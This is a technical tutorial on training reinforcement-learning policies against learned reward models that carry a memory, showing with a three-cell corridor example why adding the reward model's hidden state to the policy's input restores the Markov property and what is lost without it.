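# Training a policy on a learned reward that remembers: adding the reward model's memory to the policy's state

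## Background: rewards that depend on what happened before

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a high total of a numerical signal, the reward. Programmers often write the reward by hand. When the reward is hard to write as a formula, as for a graceful backflip, researchers instead collect people's judgements of the agent's behaviour and train a separate neural network, the reward model, to output a reward for each step in line with those judgements. Most reward models score a step from that step alone. Some also have a memory, a set of numbers that they update as the behaviour unfolds, so the same step can receive different rewards depending on what came before it. The agent's own observations may then contain nothing that explains why a step is rewarded at one time and not at another.

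### States, actions and return

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, in the simplest case a function from states to actions. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the record of its states and actions is a trajectory. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, state the usual objective, which is to maximise the expected discounted return

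$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

A process has the Markov property when, given the present state and action, knowing the earlier history would not improve a prediction of what comes next. A thrown ball's motion has this property if the state includes both position and velocity, but not if it includes only position, because the next position also depends on velocity.

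An environment's transitions can have the Markov property even when its reward does not. A Markovian reward depends only on the present state and action, while a non-Markovian reward also depends on earlier ones. For example, a coin for entering the shop is a Markovian reward. If the coin is given only after a visit to the bank, the reward is non-Markovian unless the state records that visit. Standard algorithms rely on both the transitions and the reward being Markovian.

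### Fitting a reward to judgements of whole trajectories

People seldom score every step of a trajectory. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) distinguish two dominant kinds of human feedback in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, a single label for an entire trajectory and a preference between two trajectories. The labels can be coarse; for example, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) fits reward functions to ratings in a few ordered classes. Participants in its user study, who rated robot behaviour, reported little mental effort.

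With a numerical label, the fitting is ordinary regression. The model predicts a reward for each step, the predictions add up to a predicted return, and training changes the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between that total and the label. With preferences, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the two predicted totals $G_A$ and $G_B$ into a probability that the person prefers A:

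$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{G_A}}{e^{G_A} + e^{G_B}}$$

Training then raises the probability of the choices people actually made.

In both cases the model has to infer the reward for each step from the total, and a label on a long trajectory says little about which step earned it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that shorter segments ease this credit assignment problem. But where history matters, a short segment may begin after the event that explains the judgement.

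Adding up step rewards also makes assumptions about how people judge. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preference Transformer* that most earlier work assumes the reward depends only on the current state and action, and that the person weighs all steps equally. Some recent models still make the first assumption. The network in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores each step from that step's features and then aggregates the scores.

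### Why a judgement may depend on earlier events

The simplest reason for a reward to depend on the past is that order matters in some tasks. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley et al., 2022) gives the example of judges scoring a gymnastics display made of several manoeuvres. A sum of Markovian rewards cannot express a preference about order, because two trajectories with the same state-action pairs in a different order have the same sum, whatever reward the model has learned for each pair.

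Mood is a second way that earlier events can change how people value a reward. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge et al., 2016) reviews an experiment in which people played slot machines before and after a wheel-of-fortune draw that won or lost them $7. Among participants who reported high emotional instability, the draw changed how they valued the unrelated rewards from the slot machines. Winners later preferred the machines they had played after the draw, and losers preferred the ones they had played before it, although the two sets had similar odds.

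According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its last one, and largely ignore how long it lasted. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) describes a study in which people judged another person's discomfort from a series of ratings at five-minute intervals. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 less aversive than 2-5-8, even though it adds five minutes of discomfort to the shorter series. The peak and the end together accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in the judgements, and duration added another 3 per cent. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, also from 1993, reports the same pattern in an experiment with cold water. Participants held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, and the other for 60 seconds plus 30 more while the water warmed to a still painful 15 °C. A significant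 majority chose to repeat the longer trial.

The peak–end rule holds less consistently outside the laboratory. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, followed 1,889 people for four weeks and found that peaks and ends had a disproportionate influence on later judgements of well-being, but how much depended on the wording of the question. Some earlier field studies had found only one of the two effects, or neither. Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, saw the pattern in 32 students using a vocabulary app, whose overall ratings correlated at 0.76 with the average of peak and end and at 0.31 with the plain average.

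Most of these people were judging their own feelings, whereas someone who labels data for a reward model judges a machine's behaviour, usually in a short clip. The same effects could plausibly occur in labelling, depending on how the clips are shown. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) suggests that a dynamic presentation encourages peak-end effects and that showing two clips one after the other lets the first influence how people judge the second, so its experimenters showed the videos side by side.

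Kim and colleagues offer more direct evidence, from real people's preferences between clips of simulated robots. They trained three reward models on the same preferences. One had no memory, one was recurrent, and the third was their own transformer, which reads the whole clip up to the present step and also weights steps by importance. On four maze tasks, agents averaged 20 points when trained on rewards from the model without memory, 24 with the recurrent model and 49 with the transformer. On four robot-arm tasks, the recurrent model did slightly worse than the one without memory, at 69 against 73, and the transformer reached 75. So history helped in some tasks, but because the transformer departs from both of the usual assumptions, by using history and by weighting steps, its lead cannot be attributed to history alone.

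### A reward model with a memory

Early and colleagues put all these cases into one form. A person's judgement of a trajectory is a return $G$ that still adds up over steps, but each step's reward now also depends on a memory $h$ (they call it the hidden state):

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad h_0 \text{ fixed.}$$

The subscripts depend on the order of events within a step. First, the function $\delta$ uses the current state and action to update the memory from $h_t$ to $h_{t+1}$. The reward function $R$ then takes the updated memory as input, and finally the environment moves to $s_{t+1}$. The sum has no discount factor because it represents the person's judgment of the whole trajectory. An algorithm applies discounting later, when it trains a policy on the fitted rewards.

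Mood fits this form easily. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* models momentary happiness largely as a sum of past rewards, expectations and surprises in which older items fade. A $\delta$ can update this sum without storing the past, by multiplying the old total by a constant and adding the newest item. For the effect of mood on reward, *Navigating Uncertainty* adopts a formula in which a reward $r$ feels like $r \cdot c^{\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the mood, between −1 and 1, and $c$ is a constant. This formula is an $R$ that depends on the memory. With $c = 2$, a reward of 1 feels like 1.41 at a mood of 0.5 and like 0.71 at −0.5.

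The peak-end rule is not a sum of rewards over steps, but a memory can turn it into one. The memory tracks a running score, starting from zero, that averages the worst discomfort so far and the latest discomfort. For the series 2-5-8-4, the score goes 2, 5, 8, 6. If each step's reward is minus the change in the score, the rewards are −2, −3, −3 and +2, which total −6. The memory needs to hold only the worst discomfort so far and the two latest scores. The last step is unpleasant in itself but earns a positive reward because the step before it was worse. Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should pursue a biased verdict of this kind or the experience behind it.

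In practice nobody knows $\delta$ or $R$ in advance, so Early and colleagues learn both, along with $h_0$, using a recurrent neural network. At each step in a sequence, such a network uses the same weights to compute a new vector from the current item and the previous step's vector. Early and colleagues use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type in which learned gates control how much of the old vector to keep and how much new content to add. A separate small network computes a reward from the vector. In the variant that did best on average, this small network also receives features of the current state and action directly. The only training signal is the squared error in the total.

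In one of their test tasks, an agent moves around a square and earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has first passed through a key zone. The network receives the agent's position but no information about the key. A model without memory predicted returns with a mean squared error of 7.8, compared with 0.4 for the recurrent variant that did best on average. The labels came from an oracle, a hand-written true reward function, so the result shows that a recurrent network can recover a hidden rule from totals, but not that people's judgements follow such a rule.

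Every trajectory starts with the same fixed memory $h_0$, so the model cannot represent an evaluator whose standards shift from one trajectory to the next. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined live feedback from 50 people and found that similar behaviour received quite different scores, which they attributed to rising expectations as the agent improved. However, their plots would look much the same if the scores were merely noisy.

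### The spectator condition

One restriction makes this model much easier to handle than the general problem of hidden information. The memory depends on past states and actions, but the environment does not depend on the memory. Early and colleagues speak of a second system that "spectates" on events without intervening. In symbols,

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, h_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

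Trapasso and colleagues make the same separation for rewards whose memory is the state $q$ of a finite automaton, as in a reward machine. They factor the joint probability of the next pair $(s', q')$ into $P(s' \mid s, a)\,P(q' \mid s', q)$, where the first factor does not depend on $q$.

The condition is about how the environment responds to a given action. A policy that takes $h$ as an input will act differently for different values of $h$ and so reach different states, but this does not violate the condition.

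Other settings break this condition. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats processes in which both the next observation and the reward can depend on the entire history. A person who steps in to correct a robot can also break the condition. One hypothesis in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) is that people intervene once accumulated deviations grow large enough. If so, the person's memory affects where the robot goes next. A trained reward model that replaces the person only outputs numbers, so the condition holds as long as nobody feeds those numbers back into the environment.

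### The corridor

A simplified version of the key-and-treasure task is small enough to work out by hand. A corridor has three cells: L on the left, which holds a key, M in the middle, and R on the right, which holds a treasure. The agent starts at M with $h = 0$. From M it can move left or right, and from L or R it can only return to M. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$, so a reward on the next move counts 0.9 times as much as the same reward on the present move.

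| Move | Memory after the move | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| M to L | 1 | 0 |
| L to M | unchanged | 0 |
| M to R, with $h = 1$ | 1 | 1, and the episode ends |
| M to R, with $h = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| R to M | unchanged | 0 |

The memory records whether the agent has been to L, but it doesn't affect where the agent can walk. If the key also opened a door between M and R, the spectator condition would no longer hold.

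The ending depends on $h$, but this is only a shorthand and doesn't break the condition. We could instead let the agent keep walking after the treasure and give the memory a third value, "paid", after which every reward is zero. All returns would stay the same, and the movements between cells would not depend on the memory.

The agent passes through M at the start and again after every visit to either end. The cell is the same each time. What must the agent know at M to choose between left and right?

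## Why the environment state and the reward model's memory are enough

At M, the agent needs to know whether it has already been to L, and the reward model's memory $h$ records this. A policy that receives both the cell and $h$ can go left if it doesn't have the key and right if it does. This works for every reward model built from an update function $\delta$ and a reward function $R$, because adding the memory to the state makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process.

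### The augmented process

The augmented state at time $t$ is the pair $(s_t, h_t)$. When the agent takes an action $a$, the environment draws its next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, exactly as it did before. The memory moves to $\delta(h, s, a)$ without any randomness. The probability of the next pair is the product

$$\tilde P(s', h' \mid s, h, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)\;\mathbf{1}[h' = \delta(h, s, a)],$$

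where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The reward becomes a function of the pair and the action:

$$\tilde R(s, h, a) = R(s, a, \delta(h, s, a)).$$

The actions and the discount factor stay as they were.

This process is Markov because, after any two histories that end in the same pair $(s_t, h_t)$, each action has the same reward and the same probabilities for the next pair. The starting memory $h_0$ is fixed and $\delta$ is deterministic, so a history $\tau_t = (s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t)$ determines every memory up to $h_t$. The probability of each possible $s_{t+1}$ depends only on $s_t$ and $a_t$, and the next memory and the reward depend only on $s_t$, $h_t$ and $a_t$.

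If rewards are bounded, the agent has finitely many actions and $\gamma$ is below 1, then by a standard theorem some optimal policy chooses its action from the present state $(s, h)$ alone. No other policy achieves a higher return, even if it uses the whole history. A memory made of real numbers causes no technical trouble when the environment has finitely many states and actions, because only countably many memory values can then be reached from the fixed $h_0$. "Optimal" here refers to the learned return, which is the total according to the reward model, whether or not that model is right.

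The process would be Markov even without the spectator condition. If the key also opened a door, for example, the transition probability would be $P(s' \mid s, h, a)$, which still depends only on the pair and the action. The condition matters because it splits the transition into two factors. The environment's factor is the same for every reward model, and the memory's factor is a function that one can run.

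If every episode stops after a fixed number of steps, the best action may depend on how many steps remain. In that case, the state must also include the number of steps taken, unless the reward model's memory already counts them.

The idea is older than learned reward models. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) studied planning problems in which the reward depends on the sequence of states, such as a reward for answering a request within a certain number of steps. They wrote these rewards as formulas in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. Their algorithm automatically converts such a problem into an equivalent Markov decision process, whose states hold enough history to make the reward Markovian. The hard part of this approach has always been finding the right extra information, since it is difficult to design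 by hand and the formulas require knowing the reward rule beforehand. Training a recurrent reward model on judgements removes that step because it produces $\delta$ along with $R$. The extra information is then available when policy training starts, although it is only as good as the reward model's training.

### The corridor solved

In a Markov decision process, the value of a state is the highest expected discounted return that the agent can get from there. For the augmented process it satisfies the Bellman equation,

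$$V(s, h) = \max_a \Big[ R(s, a, h') + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s', h') \Big], \qquad h' = \delta(h, s, a).$$

The value of a pair is thus the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next pair. In the corridor, we can solve the equation by working backwards from the treasure. At M with the key, going right earns 1 at once and ends the episode, while a detour to L delays that reward by two moves, so $V(M,1) = 1$. The agent at L always has the key and must return to M, so $V(L,1) = 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. From M without the key, going left leads to L and is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. Going right earns nothing and brings the agent back to the same situation two moves later.

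| Cell and memory | Move | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| M, $h = 1$ | right, to the treasure | 1 |
| M, $h = 1$ | left, to L | 0.81 |
| L, $h = 1$ | back to M | 0.9 |
| M, $h = 0$ | left, to L | 0.81 |
| M, $h = 0$ | right, to R | 0.656 |
| R, $h = 0$ | back to M | 0.729 |

The optimal policy goes left at $(M, 0)$ and right at $(M, 1)$. From the start it collects the reward on its third move, for a return of $\gamma^2 = 0.81$. The other two combinations, L without the key and R with the key while the episode is still running, never occur.

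### The pair as an information state

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, give a general test for whether a summary of the past is good enough. Let $Z_t$ be any summary that one can compute from the history $\tau_t$. It is an information state if it has two properties:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid \tau_t, a_t] = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid Z_t, a_t] \qquad \text{(reward)}$$

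$$\Pr(Z_{t+1} \mid \tau_t, a_t) = \Pr(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t, a_t) \qquad \text{(prediction)}$$

In words, once the summary and the action are known, the full history does not help predict the reward or the next summary. The pair $(s_t, h_t)$ meets both requirements. The reward $R(s_t, a_t, \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t))$ depends only on the pair and the action, and so do the probabilities of the next pair, which are given by the formula for $\tilde P$.

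The memory alone is usually not enough to determine the reward. In the corridor with $h = 1$, for example, a move to the right earns 1 from M and 0 from L. More generally, the reward model last updated $h_t$ using $s_{t-1}$ and $a_{t-1}$, before the environment moved to $s_t$. If that transition was random, the memory cannot contain its outcome.

Subramanian and colleagues prove that a policy based on an information state can match the best policy based on the full history. They work backwards from the last step, after which no reward remains and the value is zero for every history. Suppose that from step $t+1$ onwards, the value depends on the history only through $Z_{t+1}$. The value of an action at step $t$ is its expected reward plus the discounted expected value of what follows. The expected reward depends only on $Z_t$ and the action, by the reward property, and the expected later value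 depends only on the same two things, by the prediction property. The value at step $t$ therefore depends on the history only through $Z_t$, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. For processes that never end, they cut the return off at a distant step and show that the remainder shrinks to zero as that step moves later. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, all rewards after the first 100 steps add less than 0.0003 to the return.

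Neither property depends on the policy, so the augmented state remains a valid summary as the policy changes during training. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, discuss Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action for each input. By contrast, when the input is not an information state, the estimates Q-learning settles on depend on which policy collected the data.

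An information state can contain more than a policy needs. The full history, for example, is always an information state, but an unwieldy one. After 20 moves in the corridor, an agent that is still playing and stands at M can have any of 11 histories, whereas the augmented state distinguishes only two cases there. Parts of the environment state may also be superfluous. If the corridor had a lamp that alternated between red and green, a policy could ignore it, because the colour affects neither the reward nor the agent's movements. The information state may leave the lamp out, even though nobody could then fully predict the next observation. It must still include anything that determines which actions are available, a requirement that Xu (2026) states separately in *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity*. The cell provides this information in the corridor, since the agent has a choice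 only at M.

### When the policy sees only an approximate summary

Often the policy will receive something slightly worse than the exact pair, such as a compressed copy of the memory. Subramanian and colleagues bound the resulting loss. They call $Z_t$ an approximate information state if there are a reward estimate $\hat r$ and a transition estimate $\hat P$, both based on the summary and the action, such that for every history and action

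$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid \tau_t, a_t] - \hat r(Z_t, a_t)\,\big| \le \varepsilon, \qquad d\big(\Pr(Z_{t+1} \mid \tau_t, a_t),\; \hat P(\cdot \mid Z_t, a_t)\big) \le \eta.$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance between probability distributions. One then treats $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ as if they were the real process, solves for the value function $\hat V$, and follows the policy that is best according to it. Compared with the best policy that uses the full history, the loss of expected return is at most

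$$\frac{2\,(\varepsilon + \gamma \rho \eta)}{1 - \gamma}.$$

The factor $\rho$ measures how much an error in the next summary can change $\hat V$. If $d$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, then $\rho$ is the largest change in $\hat V$ per unit of distance between summaries.

The bound comes from tracking error through the Bellman equation. Let $\alpha$ be the largest gap between the true optimal value and $\hat V$. At each step, the error in the reward estimate adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the gap, the error in the next summary adds at most $\gamma \rho \eta$, and the gap at the next step adds at most $\gamma \alpha$. Therefore $\alpha \le \varepsilon + \gamma \rho \eta + \gamma \alpha$, which gives $\alpha \le (\varepsilon + \gamma\rho\eta)/(1 - \gamma)$. The bound includes a factor of 2 because $\hat V$ can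 be too low for the best policy by up to $\alpha$ and too high for the chosen policy by the same amount.

Suppose the treasure in the corridor example now gives a reward of 1 if the agent went straight for the key and 0.98 if it visited R first. The reward model's memory records that visit, but the policy still receives only the cell and the key. Predicting a reward of 0.99 in both cases gives $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The next cell and key remain perfectly predictable, so $\eta = 0$, and the bound on the loss is $2 \times 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.2$. The actual loss is zero, since going left and then right is still the best plan. The bound is loose because it allows for an error of 0.01 at every step forever, whereas the corridor gives a reward only once.

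The bound is useless if the summary leaves out the key. The reward for going right from M is then either 0 or 1, and the summary doesn't show which, so the best estimate is 0.5 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. This makes the bound at least 10, though no policy in the corridor can lose more than 0.81. The bound is best suited to memories made of real numbers that the policy receives nearly intact. If the next summary is predictable to within 0.01 in Wasserstein distance and $\hat V$ changes by at most 1 per unit change in the summary, the prediction error adds at most $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.18$ to the loss.

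Both errors can be measured from data, so one can also train a summary to make them small. Subramanian and colleagues add a weighted sum of the two squared errors to the training objective of a recurrent agent. According to Sinha and Mahajan, this clearly improved on a plain LSTM agent in the larger and more complicated tasks of a grid-world benchmark. But this training doesn't quite provide the guarantee, because it reduces the average error over the histories the agent meets, while the bound depends on the worst error over all histories.

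### An LSTM's memory has two parts

When the reward model is an LSTM, the $h$ of the theory is larger than what people usually call its hidden state. An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, an output $y$ and a cell vector $c$. At each step it computes

$$c_{t+1} = f \odot c_t + i \odot g, \qquad y_{t+1} = o \odot \tanh(c_{t+1}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f$, the input gate $i$, the output gate $o$ and the new content $g$ all depend on the current step's features and on $y_t$. The next output thus depends on $c_t$ as well as on $y_t$. The theorem needs $h_t = (y_t, c_t)$.

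If the policy receives only $y$ from the LSTM, it can miss a difference in the cell that affects later rewards. Suppose a single-unit LSTM has a cell value of 0.5 and an output gate of 0.80 after one history, and a cell value of 2 and an output gate of about 0.38 after another. Since $\tanh(0.5) \approx 0.46$ and $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$, the output is about 0.37 in both cases. If the environment state is also the same, the policy cannot distinguish the two histories. Suppose the same step then follows in both, and the network keeps its cell almost unchanged and opens the output gate almost fully. The outputs become roughly 0.46 and 0.96, and the small network that turns outputs into rewards can give them very different scores.

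Early and colleagues describe the extra input to their agents only as the LSTM's hidden state, which in common software libraries means the output vector, and they don't mention the cell. They limited this hidden state to two numbers in all their tasks, so the complete memory would have had four. The output alone may still be enough, as it would be in the key task if it always revealed whether the agent has the key. But the theorem no longer guarantees this, so it has to be tested. Giving the policy both vectors avoids the problem but makes the input larger, and with several LSTM layers the input must include both vectors from each layer. The gated recurrent unit, another common recurrent network, carries only one vector per layer, so its output is its whole memory.

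### Which memory goes with which state

The updated memory $h_{t+1}$ depends on the action $a_t$, so the agent cannot have it when choosing $a_t$. Yet Early and colleagues write that the agent observes $s_t$ together with $h_{t+1}$. If they mean that the agent receives this pair only after acting, then it lacks $s_{t+1}$, the state in which it must choose its next action.

In one workable order, the agent reads $(s_t, h_t)$ and then chooses $a_t$. After the reward model scores the step and the environment moves to its next state, the agent reads $(s_{t+1}, h_{t+1})$, the new state and the updated memory.

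Giving the policy the reward model's memory one step late can lower the return. In a variant of the corridor, the reward model registers the key when the agent leaves L. Suppose a bug gives the policy the memory from one step earlier. The agent goes to L and comes back to M with the key, but the policy still receives $h = 0$. Following the rule "left without the key, right with it", the agent goes to L again. The policy receives $h = 1$ only when the agent comes back to M a second time, and the agent then turns right. The return falls from $\gamma^2 = 0.81$ to $\gamma^4 \approx 0.66$, even though the reward model and the policy's rule are both correct.

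Early and colleagues reset the reward model's memory to its learned starting value whenever the environment resets. Without this, when the agent in the corridor began its second episode, the memory would still record the key from the first. The reward model would then score the new episode from a starting memory that never occurred in its training.

### Reward models that read later steps

The construction also assumes that a step's reward is determined when the step happens, but some reward models score a step only after processing what came later. *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) considers settings in which the agent receives one reward for a whole stretch of behaviour, called a bag. Its model, a transformer, divides the reward among the steps using bidirectional attention, so each step's score can depend on every other step in the bag, earlier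 or later. This can help identify which step deserved the credit, but the network has no memory that it updates as events unfold, so there is nothing to add to the policy's state in the middle of a bag.

In *EBaReT* (2025), a system for automated advertising bids, the reward for a step depends on later steps. A network gives each step in a bag a positive weight, and the step receives the bag's total reward multiplied by its share of the weights. Suppose a bag of two steps has a total reward of 12. If both steps have weight 1, each receives 6. If the second step has weight 3 instead, and the total is the same, the first step receives only 3, although nothing about it has changed. The expected reward for the first step therefore depends on what the policy will do next. Even the full history does not determine this expected reward, so no summary of the past can have the reward property for all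 policies.

If the shares add up to the bag's total, as they do here, we can avoid this problem by giving the entire total as reward at the end of the bag. The return is then the same apart from discounting, and the reward depends only on steps that have already happened, so a record of the steps since the bag began can serve as the memory. However, the policy gets its reward later, which brings back the credit assignment problem that dividing the total was meant to ease.

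Other methods compute the scores after the episode ends and use them only as a training signal. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) trains a transformer to predict the return of a whole episode and derives step rewards from its attention weights. *AttnSR* (2026) compares the outcome of each completed trajectory with a running average of outcomes. The average combines 99 per cent of its old value with 1 per cent of the latest batch's mean. This comparison sets the sign of the added step rewards, so the same trajectory can earn positive rewards early in training and negative ones later, when the average has risen. An algorithm that updates the policy between episodes can use such scores, but they are not a fixed reward function on any augmented state of the kind described here.

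When a transformer reads only up to the present step, the steps it has read so far are a valid memory, and $\delta$ appends the latest one. The difficulty is that this memory grows with every step unless the transformer reads only a fixed number of recent steps. Early and colleagues, however, regard transformers in general as an unnatural fit because they have no direct counterpart to a memory carried forward.

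### Random and hidden memories

So far the memory has been deterministic and open to inspection, as in a trained network running on one's own computer. Kausik and colleagues instead model a live judge, a person whose reactions depend on internal states such as amusement or frustration, which nobody else can see and which may change at random. At each step, the internal state $u_t$ comes from a distribution $w_t$ that can depend on the current state and action and on all previous states, actions and internal states. The reward is $r_t(s_t, u_t, a_t)$, and the policy can use only the visible history.

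Randomness alone would do little damage. If the policy could see the memory, and its next value depended only on the present pair and action, one would just replace the indicator in $\tilde P$ by a probability, and the pair would still be Markov. Hidden memory is the harder problem. Kausik and colleagues deal with it by averaging. Let $g_t$ be the distribution of $u_t$ given only the visible states and actions up to and including $a_t$. They define two versions of a policy's expected return:

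$$V_w(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t(s_t, u_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad V_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{u \sim g_t}\, r_t(s_t, u, a_t)\Big].$$

The first expectation averages over the internal states as they actually evolve. The outer expectation in the second averages over visible trajectories only, and the internal state enters separately at each step through its distribution $g_t$. By their Lemma 1, $V_w = V_g$ for every policy that chooses actions based on the visible history. The internal states affect neither the environment nor the policy, so they cannot change how likely a visible trajectory is. That leaves only the rewards to average over the internal states, which can be done one step at a time because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The result would not carry over directly to a policy that also sees its rewards as they arrive, because those rewards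 would reveal information about the internal state.

The corridor shows what such a policy should do. Suppose that the judge has an even chance of noticing the key each time the agent reaches L, and rewards the treasure only after noticing. Any visit to R ends the episode, so the agent cannot use the reward there to learn whether the judge has noticed. After $n$ visits to L, the probability that the judge has noticed is $b = 1 - 0.5^n$, which is also the expected reward for going right. One visit gives an expected return of $0.81 \times 0.5 \approx 0.41$, two visits give $0.656 \times 0.75 \approx 0.49$, and three give $0.531 \times 0.875 \approx 0.47$. The best policy is therefore to visit L twice before going right. If the agent could see whether the judge had noticed, it would go right as soon as that happened, for an expected return of about 0.68.

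In this example, the probability $b$ serves as the memory. It starts at 0 and updates deterministically to $(1 + b)/2$ at each arrival at L, so the cell and $b$ together form an augmented state like any other. A similar update exists whenever the next internal state depends only on the current internal state, environment state and action. Kausik and colleagues allow the next internal state to depend on the entire past. Then $(s, u)$ need not be Markov, and even a policy that could see $u$ might lack information it needs.

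The raw history can always serve as the state, but there are too many histories. With $S$ environment states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps in an episode, there can be up to $(SA)^H$ sequences of states and actions. For 3 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, that is about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$. Kausik and colleagues show that treating each history as a separate state increases regret, the total shortfall against the best policy over all training episodes. The part of their regret bound that comes from not knowing the transitions would grow as $(SA)^{\Omega(H)}$, exponentially in the length of the episode. Their own algorithm avoids this by using the spectator condition. It learns the transitions between visible states as an ordinary Markov problem and confines the dependence on history to the reward function. That part of the bound then grows only polynomially in $S$, $A$ and $H$. For this analysis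 they assume that the visible history determines the internal state, so the memory is hidden but not random.

In an example from Kausik and colleagues, a small memory is enough to represent the best policy but does not help the agent find it. A combination lock has $H$ digits with $A$ options each, and a click follows a digit only if all digits so far are correct. The environment never changes visibly, so the agent has to rely on memory, but it only needs to remember the current position and whether all digits so far are correct. This is enough whether the agent hears every click or gets feedback only after the last digit. If every click is audible, a four-digit lock with ten options per digit takes at most 40 attempts. If feedback comes only after the last digit, there are 10,000 combinations to search, and Kausik and colleagues prove that over $T$ episodes every algorithm's regret grows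 at least in proportion to $\sqrt{A^H T}$.

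## What is lost when the policy cannot see the memory

A policy that receives only the cell as input gets the same input at M whether or not the agent has the key. Because of this aliasing, the policy cannot distinguish two situations that call for different actions. Aliasing also harms the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future return and guides changes to the policy. A critic without the memory can spoil training even in a task where the policy needs no memory.

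### The best memoryless policy in the corridor

The agent has a choice only at M, so there are two deterministic memoryless policies. "Always left" fetches the key and then walks between M and L forever. "Always right" walks between M and R without ever having the key. Both earn 0, while the policy that sees the memory earns 0.81.

Choosing at random does better. Suppose the policy goes right with probability $p$ at every visit to M, and let $V_0$ and $V_1$ be the expected returns from M without and with the key. Then

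$$V_1 = p + (1-p)\gamma^2 V_1, \qquad V_0 = (1-p)\gamma^2 V_1 + p\gamma^2 V_0.$$

The factor $\gamma^2$ appears because a trip to either end and back to M takes two moves. Solving for $V_0$ gives

$$V_0 = \frac{p(1-p)\gamma^2}{\big[1-(1-p)\gamma^2\big]\big[1-p\gamma^2\big]}.$$

The denominator expands to $1-\gamma^2+p(1-p)\gamma^4$, so $V_0$ depends on $p$ only through $p(1-p)$ and increases with it. The best choice is therefore $p = 1/2$, which gives a return of 0.572, 29 per cent less than the return of the policy with memory.

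This policy is the best memoryless one only from the start of the episode. From M with the key, its expected return is 0.84, whereas "always right" would earn 1. When a policy sees the full state, a single policy is best from every state. Under aliasing, the best memoryless policy can depend on where the agent starts, so the phrase "the best memoryless policy" is meaningful only for a specified starting point.

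A policy that could count its steps would get the full 0.81 by going left on the first move and right on the third, because in this corridor the step count is enough to determine whether the agent has the key. It would not be enough if a move to the left sometimes landed the agent in R instead.

### Why the critic never credits fetching the key

A learning agent may not find even the best memoryless policy. After the agent takes action $a$ on input $x$, Q-learning moves its estimate $Q(x, a)$ towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action at the next input. If the input is the cell alone, the agent has one estimate for "right" at M and one for "left", and it uses the same two estimates before and after it fetches the key.

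Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, analysed how such estimates converge when the agent's behaviour stays fixed during learning and it keeps trying every action in every state. Each estimate converges to an average over the true states that share the input, weighted by how often the agent visits each one.

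In the corridor these weights are simple. An agent that goes right with probability $p$ visits M on average $1/(1-p)$ times per episode without the key and $1/p$ times with it. It therefore has the key on a share $1-p$ of its visits. The estimates settle at the solution of

$$Q(M, \text{right}) = (1-p) + p\gamma^2\, Q(M, \text{right}), \qquad Q(M, \text{left}) = \gamma^2\, Q(M, \text{right}).$$

A share $1-p$ of the moves to the right reach the treasure with the key. The rest, and all moves to the left, lead back to M two moves later, where Q-learning uses the value of the better action. The better action must be "right", because the value of "left" is only 0.81 times the better action's value.

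With uniform exploration ($p = 1/2$), the critic estimates 0.84 for right and 0.68 for left. The greedy policy always takes the action with the higher estimate, so it goes right at every visit and earns 0. Even the policy with memory cannot earn as much as 0.84 from the start.

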